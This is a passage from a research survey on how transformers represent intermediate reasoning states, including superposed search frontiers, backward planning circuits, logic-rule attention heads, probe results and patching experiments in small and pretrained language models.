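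After the edit, a model that looks up its next step by state would have no clear state to use. If its later layers read the two sums instead, the edit would work, and the model would in effect be using bits despite its one-hot code. The experimenter therefore has to check the model's next steps, because the probes can't distinguish these two cases.

The average hidden states alone give a hint about which code the model uses. The change from "neither" to "stick only" is the same vector as the change from "string only" to "both" in the bit code, but the two changes are perpendicular in the one-hot code. The automaton task that mixes permutations with addition modulo 5 would suit these tests because each of its 60 states is a pair of independent parts.

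### A search frontier in one vector

A model that explores several branches of a graph in parallel has to store a set of nodes. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies this with COCONUT, a method in which the model's last hidden state, called a continuous thought, is fed back in as the next input instead of a chosen token. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, a starting node and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable.

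They construct a two-layer transformer whose thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over the nodes v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start and u_v is the embedding of node v. The embeddings are perpendicular unit vectors, so the dot product of t_c with u_v is 1/√|V_c| for every node in the set and 0 for every other node. Apart from the scale, this superposition is a list of bits with one bit per node.

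Take a graph with edges r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c and b→d, where r is the start. After one step, the thought contains r, a and b. The first layer has copied the two ends of each edge onto the token that closes it. In the second layer, the thought attends to the edges whose source it contains and adds their targets. Here that means all five edges, and if each gets a fifth of the attention, the weights change like this:

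| Node | Thought after one step | Added by attention | Sum | After the MLP and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.577 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.447 |
| a | 0.577 | 0.2 | 0.777 | 0.447 |
| b | 0.577 | 0.2 | 0.777 | 0.447 |
| c | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.447 |
| d | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.447 |

Node c gets twice as much weight as d because two edges lead to c. The MLP then sets every weight above a small threshold to 1 and every other weight to 0, much like the clamp in the Horn-rule transformer. At the end, an answer token compares the candidates' weights in the thought.

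The number of steps only needs to be about the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes. For transformers that have a fixed number of layers and write out their steps, the best known result takes on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes.

### Equal weights in theory, graded weights after training

Zhu and colleagues also used this method to train a two-layer model on problems that take three or four steps, showing it one correct path for each. The model solved nearly all of them. A two-layer model that wrote out its steps solved about 75%, and a 12-layer one solved 83%. Guessing would score 50%.

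They then plotted histograms of the dot products between the thoughts and the node embeddings. Reached nodes scored well above unreached ones, but their scores were graded, whereas a thought that recorded only membership would give every reached node the same score. Nodes on the search frontier, which are exactly as many steps from the start as the model has taken, scored higher than nodes reached earlier, and frontier nodes on the path to the solution scored highest.

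The attention that each thought pays to the edges follows the same order. These are average scores, summed over the attention heads:

| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source not reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Source reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Source on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the path to the solution | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

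The second row includes the frontier and solution edges, so by step 4 the remaining reached edges must average less than 0.29, not far above the 0.12 for unreached ones. The model attends little to nodes it has already passed, whereas bits in a proof state stay on once they are set. The trained thought is more like a planning state that emphasises the most promising next steps.

The emphasis on solution nodes does not seem to depend on training on the correct path. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training another model with a random frontier node as the target at each stage. It was also nearly perfect, and its weights showed a similar pattern. The researchers leave the cause open. Training on the final answer might be enough to favour nodes that lead to it.

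The follow-up paper, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), analyses why training leads the model to keep several branches at once. It tracks μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges whose source node it contains. If μ is too small, the model can't tell relevant edges from irrelevant ones, and if it is too large, nodes with many incoming edges get most of the weight. In the example graph, c would get a score of 2μ and d a score of μ, so after a softmax the ratio of their weights would be e^μ, or about 2.7 when μ is 1 and 148 when μ is 5. Under mild assumptions, μ provably grows at first during COCONUT training and then stays bounded, so the branches keep comparable weights.

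Comparable weights can still be unequal, and in the theory they depend on the number of incoming edges. The proof also assumes that the thought entering each training stage already has equal weights, and it omits the MLP that would equalise them again. It therefore explains why a set survives in the thought, but not why the weights would be equal, as they are in the hand-built model.

These histograms show the raw values, which a linear probe's accuracy does not, and in this model they are evidence against a two-valued code. They don't show whether the model uses the weights. One could test this by removing b from the thought after the first step and checking whether d disappears from the next thought while c stays.

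### Planning backwards from the goal

A planner that works backward from the goal can avoid storing a whole frontier when each node on the way back has only one predecessor. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a star graph, in which several paths leave the starting node and one of them ends at the goal. The model has to write the path from start to goal. Only the first step is difficult, because every later node has a single outgoing edge.

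The usual training objective, next-token prediction, fails on this task. During training, the model is given the correct path so far and can predict most nodes by following the only edge that leaves the latest node. It never learns to choose the first step, and with two paths it gets 50% right. Multi-token prediction adds output heads that predict tokens further ahead. With one extra token and 500,000 training examples, accuracy reached 100%. At test time, both kinds of model generate one token at a time.

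A small example shows how the successful model plans. The prompt is the sequence 3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6, 0, 3. The first eight numbers are the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, and the last two are the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The correct path is 3, 6, 0, so the model has to write 6 next. It needs two layers:

1. In the first layer, each of two positions copies the number before it. The last position copies the goal, 0. The fourth position, which holds the 0 in the edge 6→0, copies 6.
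2. In the second layer, the last position uses the goal it has copied to search the edges for another 0. It finds the fourth position and copies the 6 that the first layer put there.

Huang and colleagues give weights that do this with an error that shrinks exponentially as the weights grow. They found the same attention pattern in a trained two-layer model with the extra head, but not in one trained on next tokens alone. The extra head helps because it reads the first layer directly and is trained to predict the goal, which is always one position back. The first layer therefore learns to copy the previous number before the second layer has learned anything. Without the extra head, early training pushes the first layer away from that position. Their proof covers only this tiny graph and assumes that some weights are fixed and that the layers are trained one after the other.

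This circuit needs no stored list of subgoals. The last position first holds the goal, then the node that leads to it, each as one symbol. Attention finds the connection between them in the prompt. Huang and colleagues report similar attention patterns in an 8-layer model on graphs with five paths of five nodes. To choose the first step, a model has to work back through three intermediate nodes, but at each stage it needs only the node it found last. Once it has written the first step, it can follow the edges forward.

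A probe might still find what looks like a list. Layers add to the hidden state, so nodes found earlier may remain there after the search has moved on. Because these are exactly the nodes the path requires, labelling them would give the same kind of "needed" bits that Ye and colleagues decoded in school mathematics. To test whether the model uses the apparent list, an experimenter could remove one node from the hidden state after the next one has been found. If the path stays the same, the list was only a by-product of the search.

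Other problems probably need more memory. In 3-SAT, predicting seven tokens ahead raised the share of correct answers from 10.4% to 87.5%, and Huang and colleagues argue that the model must work out the full assignment before it writes the first value. The variables in a formula constrain one another, so a chain of single lookups from a goal would generally not be enough. A stored list of bits would therefore be more likely in a model that solves such formulas without first writing out a search than in one that traces paths through a star graph.

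## Evidence from pretrained language models

A small trained transformer searches a star graph by starting from the goal and looking up one edge at a time. Pretrained language models similarly solve a short logic problem by using the question to find a rule and the rule to find a fact. Researchers have also decoded truth values, planning variables and final answers from such models. But they have mostly labelled hidden states with the final answer instead of the propositions derived so far. High probe scores have also not reliably shown which information the models use.

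### One logic problem in small and large models

*A Implies B* (2024) studies a small transformer trained from scratch and three pretrained models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. A typical problem for the pretrained models gives the rules that P or Q implies R and that S implies T, along with the facts that P is true, Q is false and S is true. The model must determine whether R is true.

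After four or six solved examples, the model has to write a minimal proof, which here starts with "P is true". The first token requires the most hidden computation, because before writing "P" the model has to find the rule that concludes R and the facts about the rule's premises, then choose the fact that settles the question. Mistral wrote correct proofs for about 70% of problems with "or", and Gemma-2-9B for about 83%. Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on a version with both "and" and "or".

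The main intervention used pairs of prompts that differed only in the question. Asking about R makes the proof start with P, and asking about T makes it start with S. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the other prompt, and measured how far the model's preference shifted from one variable to the other. In Gemma-2-9B, this picked out 13 of the model's 672 heads, which fall into four families:

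| Family | Layers | What a typical head attends to | Share of attention | Score without the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19–23 | The conclusion of the queried rule | Over 85% | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | 20–24 | The variable in the question | About 50% | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | 24–26 | The sentence with the right fact | About 60% | 0.17 |
| Decision | 28–30 | The variable to write | About 80% | −1.11 |

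The last column comes from a test of whether these heads are enough on their own. The researchers fixed every other head, from the question onwards, to its output from the other prompt. On their scale, 1 is the model's normal preference for the correct variable, and −1 is an equally strong preference for the other prompt's variable. The 13 heads together scored 0.94, and removing any family of heads eliminated most of the effect.

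Most of the MLPs had little influence. In the hand-built Horn-rule transformer, the MLP turns counts back into bits, and the pretrained model's circuit has no obvious equivalent.

### Where the small model differs

The small transformer has three layers with three heads each and no MLPs. It solves a longer problem, in which the conclusion is two rules away from the facts. One chain of rules contains an "and" or an "or", and the other is a simple chain. After training on two million examples, the model reached 100% accuracy across all tokens of the proof.

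The model's second layer produces a signal at the question's variable, which the third layer uses to identify the chain the question is about. The signal lies along one direction and is positive for the simple chain and negative for the branching one. To test this, the researchers averaged the second layer's output over 1,000 questions about the simple chain. When they subtracted this average on 500 such questions, the model consistently wrote the correct first variable for the branching chain instead.

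The reverse edit only partly worked. Adding the average to questions about the branching chain moved over 95% of the third layer's attention to the question's variable, as happens for the simple chain. But in over 90% of cases the model didn't write the simple chain's first variable. The hidden states from the question onwards probably didn't contain that variable, since linear classifiers trained to find it there never exceeded 32.7% accuracy.

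This signal is the closest thing in these experiments to a bit that a trained model causally uses, but it encodes the type of question rather than a derived proposition. Its size also varies across problems, so one would need a histogram to tell whether it takes only two values or a range of values that can still be separated into two classes.

The first two layers work out part of the answer for the branching chain. A linear classifier was trained on the second layer's hidden state to predict the correct first variable. With "or", it always chose a variable listed as true in the facts, and with "and", one listed as false, but it could not reliably identify which chain the variable belonged to. The third layer adds that information. Two of its heads attend to the rules, and a linear probe on their combined output recovered both starting variables of the branching chain with over 98% accuracy.

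| | Three-layer model | Mistral and Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from facts to conclusion | Two rules | One rule |
| Effect of the question | Sets a signal for the type of chain | Leads to the queried rule |
| Use of the facts | Early layers pick out variables with a useful truth value | Later heads attend to the relevant fact |
| Choice of the first token | Mixed with finding the rule's variables | Separate decision heads |

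Both the pretrained models and the small model combine the question, the rules and the facts before they write anything. The small model merges the processing of these inputs, which the pretrained models keep more separate. Differences in problem length and architecture may explain some of this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Compared with the other Gemma model, the 27B model has extra heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and some of its fact-processing heads influence the output directly rather than through the decision heads.

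### Routing or a proof state

These experiments don't show a list of derived propositions in either kind of model. In Gemma-2-9B, the question's position holds information about one rule, which resembles the single node in the star-graph circuit more than a vector of bits. The model uses its rule-locating heads again when it later writes the rule itself.

The researchers did find truth values in a second intervention. They swapped the facts, so that P became false and Q true, and patched only the attention keys in the sentences that state the facts. This made the model more likely to start its proof with Q. The hidden states in those sentences therefore encode whether the given facts are true in a form that later heads use, as in the spread layout of the small logic models. But these truth values are in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show whether the keys take two values or a range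 of values.

*A Implies B* describes the pretrained models as "lazy" because the circuit becomes active mainly after the question. However, the main experiment couldn't have detected earlier computation, since two prompts that differ only in the question have identical hidden states before it, and patching those states changes nothing. Gemma could have computed that R is true by the end of the facts and stored the result there. A probe trained at the last fact to predict the truth of R could test this, using problems where the same words lead to different conclusions.

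In the small model, the classifier finds the partial answer in an early layer, but at a position after the question. So this result also leaves open whether the model computed the answer before processing the question.

### Probes during written deductions

PrOntoQA problems use invented words, so world knowledge doesn't help. A typical chain starts with "Sam is a zumpus" and applies rules such as "all zumpus are impus" until it reaches a verdict. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* fitted linear probes at every layer to the hidden state at the end of each step, and reports one accuracy per model:

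| Model | Probe accuracy | Task accuracy | Margin lost after corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.7% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8% | 100% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.7% | 99% | −52.5% |

The probes' label is the problem's final true-or-false answer, which is the same at every step. If Sam turns out not to be a wumpus, every hidden state in that chain is labeled "false", including the one right after the model establishes that he is an impus. Labels for a proof state would cover each property separately and change as the chain went on.

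The paper gives no baseline for these accuracies. All the steps of a problem share a label, so a probe could score well by recognising the problem if some of its steps were in the training data and others in the test data. Three differently trained models also score almost the same, so the probes may be detecting something in the text itself, such as the wording of the question.

The last column of the table shows whether the models rely on the written steps. The researchers corrupted one step, for example by changing "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus", and cut off everything after it. They computed what share of its lead over the closest rival the correct answer lost. The figures here follow the paper's tables because its text swaps Llama and DeepSeek. DeepSeek lost most of its lead, while Gemma's lead grew by half. The probes scored the same on both models, so their accuracy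 does not show how much either model depends on its chain.

The same paper reports that Gemma can encode the right information and still fail to name the next closing bracket in a sequence such as "[ { <". Probes recovered the number of open brackets with 82.0% accuracy, but the model got none of the answers right. This evidence is limited because each written step states the number of open brackets, so a probe at the end of the step may be reading it from the text. That number also doesn't determine the answer, which depends on the type of the last open bracket.

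When the final answer is less readily apparent, probes may not detect it until late in the chain. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, an online post, probed Gemma-3-27B on 500 two-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. The chains averaged 260 tokens. Probe accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's accuracy only in the last 10. The post concludes that the model uses its chain as a scratchpad and computes the answer at the end. However, with only 500 questions and about 5,000 coordinates per hidden state, the probes could easily have missed a weaker signal.

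*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies something closer to a planning state. It probes an agent in a grid world for whether the agent has a key, whether a door is open, and where the agent is. Probes for the key were right 100% of the time before the agent reasoned and 89.5% afterwards. For the agent's exact position, one of 39, accuracy fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. If the model were continually updating a working record of these variables, we would expect them to stay readable while it reasons. They may instead be traces of the agent's observations that fade as the text continues, or the model may move them to token positions that the probe doesn't read.

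### What a failed patch shows

Patching avoids some of these problems because it tests how a hidden state affects the model's output. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* patched chain-of-thought states into prompts that asked for a direct answer, replacing the prompt's last hidden state at one of three late layers. The answer was recovered with 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's.

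The other 83% and 72% of states may still have contained the answer. Without any patch, Llama answers 46% of questions correctly from the direct prompt and Qwen answers 52%, so the typical patch lowered accuracy. A likely reason is that a late hidden state mostly encodes the next word, so a state taken from the middle of a sentence may make the model continue that sentence, whatever else the state contains.

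A patch can also fail because the information is spread over many positions, or because the patch is at a late layer and few layers remain to process it. A failed patch therefore shows only that the patched state, at that layer and position, wasn't enough to produce the answer.

A successfully patched state might carry the answer, a partial result or a plan. The study's next experiment narrows these possibilities slightly. For each question, the researchers averaged the states that recovered the answer and subtracted half the average of those that didn't. Rotating the direct prompt's last hidden state towards the resulting direction raised accuracy to 85% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Averaging these directions over all the questions in a task removed the benefit, and accuracy was 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen.

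The directions carry information specific to each question, which fits a stored answer or partial result. A shared switch for "reason about this" should have survived the averaging. Finding the directions also required the correct answer, which the researchers used to sort the states. When they trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy was the same as without the rotation.

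### Truth directions and graded features

Many researchers have looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. On the animal statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 on the same architecture with random weights. The probes also worked to some extent on statements joined by "and" or "or", although on three topics they did worse with "or".

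The probes did worse when they were trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones. They beat chance on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Like stone colour in Othello, the label is an "exclusive or", in this case of whether the affirmative statement is true and whether the sentence contains "not". A weaker model might represent both features without linearly representing their exclusive or.

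These results concern facts the model learned in training, not conclusions it derived from premises. They also don't show whether the encoding is binary, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The variance ratio that Bao and colleagues use to choose a layer is more relevant. It peaks at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Llama-2-7B it has a clear peak for only one topic, translations from Spanish. The degree of separation between the two groups therefore depends on the layer, the model and the topic.

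Other evidence points to graded states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave pretrained models sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a probability for each unseen state and update it after every symbol. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations, and a control with shuffled probabilities did not explain the probes' success.

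The histogram test cannot distinguish a binary code from a graded one when the premises leave no doubt, as is always the case in crafting problems and PrOntoQA. A model that stores probabilities would store values near 0 or 1 for these problems, so its readings would also form two clean peaks. To distinguish the two codes, an experimenter would have to include premises such as "the player probably has wool" and check whether the readings move to intermediate values.

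Quirke and colleagues found that making sparse-autoencoder features binary lost information, which also suggests graded values. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a true-or-false probe for Gemma-2-9B into features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe also mattered most to the model's output. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

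A probe's direction can therefore combine several features, only some of which the model uses. A histogram of activations along that direction would also combine them, and could look graded even if one of the features were binary. The binary hypothesis is about how activations for individual propositions are distributed during multi-step reasoning, and none of these studies measures that.

### Readable information that doesn't steer

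In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked the gap between reading and steering during the training of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, at six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. By step 1,000 of 143,000, linear probes could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size, but the models' outputs contained little of the same information. In the 12B model, the output's AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training.

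Xun then added a step of length 1 along the probe's direction and compared its effect with that of equally long steps in random directions. The effects did not detectably differ in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint. The step along the probe's direction was harmful at four early checkpoints and helpful at one. About two of the 48 results would fall outside the normal range by chance, so the single helpful result is weak evidence of a real benefit.

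Probes that succeed after only 1,000 training steps may be detecting words in the prompt, since a model has learned little by then. The edit tests only one direction at one place. Its failure shows that the best direction for decoding the information isn't a good one for changing it, but the model could still use the same information along another direction. Xun reports that larger edits had no more effect, so the edit is unlikely to have failed because it was too small.

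A similar lag exists between layers. *From Brewing to Resolution* found that when models reason about code, a linear probe can recover the answer many layers before the model itself can decode it.

Steering can also succeed where probes fail. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that in 5 of the 72 task-model combinations tested in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, adding a vector steered the output even though three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had failed to find the answer. A failed probe, like a failed patch, is therefore inconclusive.

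### What seems to carry over

Retrieval is the best-supported link between small and large models. The star-graph model, BERT with hand-set weights and Gemma's circuit all use attention to match related items in the prompt. Mistral and Gemma have similar circuits despite coming from different developers, so this method probably isn't an accident of one training run.

Some evidence also supports the spread layout. In Gemma, fact sentences carry truth values that later attention heads use. In Llama, hidden states at the ends of statements encode truth along a shared direction across several topics. A model that uses a common direction to mark each statement as true or false where it occurs would have much of what it needs for forward chaining.

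Some pretrained models also seem to use their written steps to reach their answers. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, conclude from multi-step arithmetic that models compute their answers as the chain proceeds. DeepSeek's reliance on its PrOntoQA chains agrees with this, though Gemma's results on the same problems don't. Looking things up in the text is therefore the mechanism that carries over best to pretrained models, and a model that does this has less need for a stored vector of bits.

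### Obstacles to extrapolation

The small models have a fixed list of propositions. Ordinary text can express an unlimited number, so a model can't reserve a coordinate for each one. The spread layout suits this open-ended set better than a single vector does.

Rules with quantifiers quickly increase the number of possible propositions, because a rule such as "All zumpus are impus" applies to everyone in the problem. With 20 individuals and 50 properties, there are 1,000 possible propositions, and a single relation such as "is taller than" adds another 380. A phrase like "the mother of" can be repeated without limit, so some sets of rules produce infinitely many propositions. A model that handles such rules has to create records as it needs them, which none of the bit-vector constructions do.

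Uncertain premises cause a different problem. Suppose the player has either string or a stick, but not both, and each is equally likely. Two bits can't express this. Two separate probabilities of 0.5 can't either, because they would be the same if the items were independent. The model would also have to store the connection between the items.

In ordinary text, it is also unclear which token to probe. Every variable in the problems from *A Implies B* is one token, but in ordinary text the same proposition may take several words, be phrased in different ways or be replaced by a pronoun. Its truth value could be stored at the last word of the sentence, at the full stop or at a later mention, and a probe at the wrong position would miss it.

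Language models are also trained less directly to represent proof states. The one-layer models learned from complete proof states, and the parity proofs use targets of exactly 1 and −1. A language model learns mainly to predict text of every kind, and is often trained further on instructions and preferences. An internal proof state helps it in training only to the extent that the state improves its outputs, and nothing in that training requires the state to be stored at two levels. The models in these experiments are also much smaller than today's strongest systems, and most had no training in reasoning at length.

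Varied data also introduces confounds. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) points out that when researchers take each type of reasoning from a different dataset, vocabulary and formatting differ along with the label. A probe can then identify the dataset without detecting anything about the reasoning.

The hardest obstacle is that, for most natural problems, nobody can list which propositions a model should have derived by a given sentence, so researchers probe for the final answer instead. PrOntoQA could avoid this problem because its rules determine exactly which properties an entity such as Sam has at each step. An experimenter could label every property separately, probe for those that follow from the premises but aren't yet in the text, and plot the raw probe scores. Changing the activations behind one of these scores and checking which sentence the model writes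 next would test whether the model uses the stored property.
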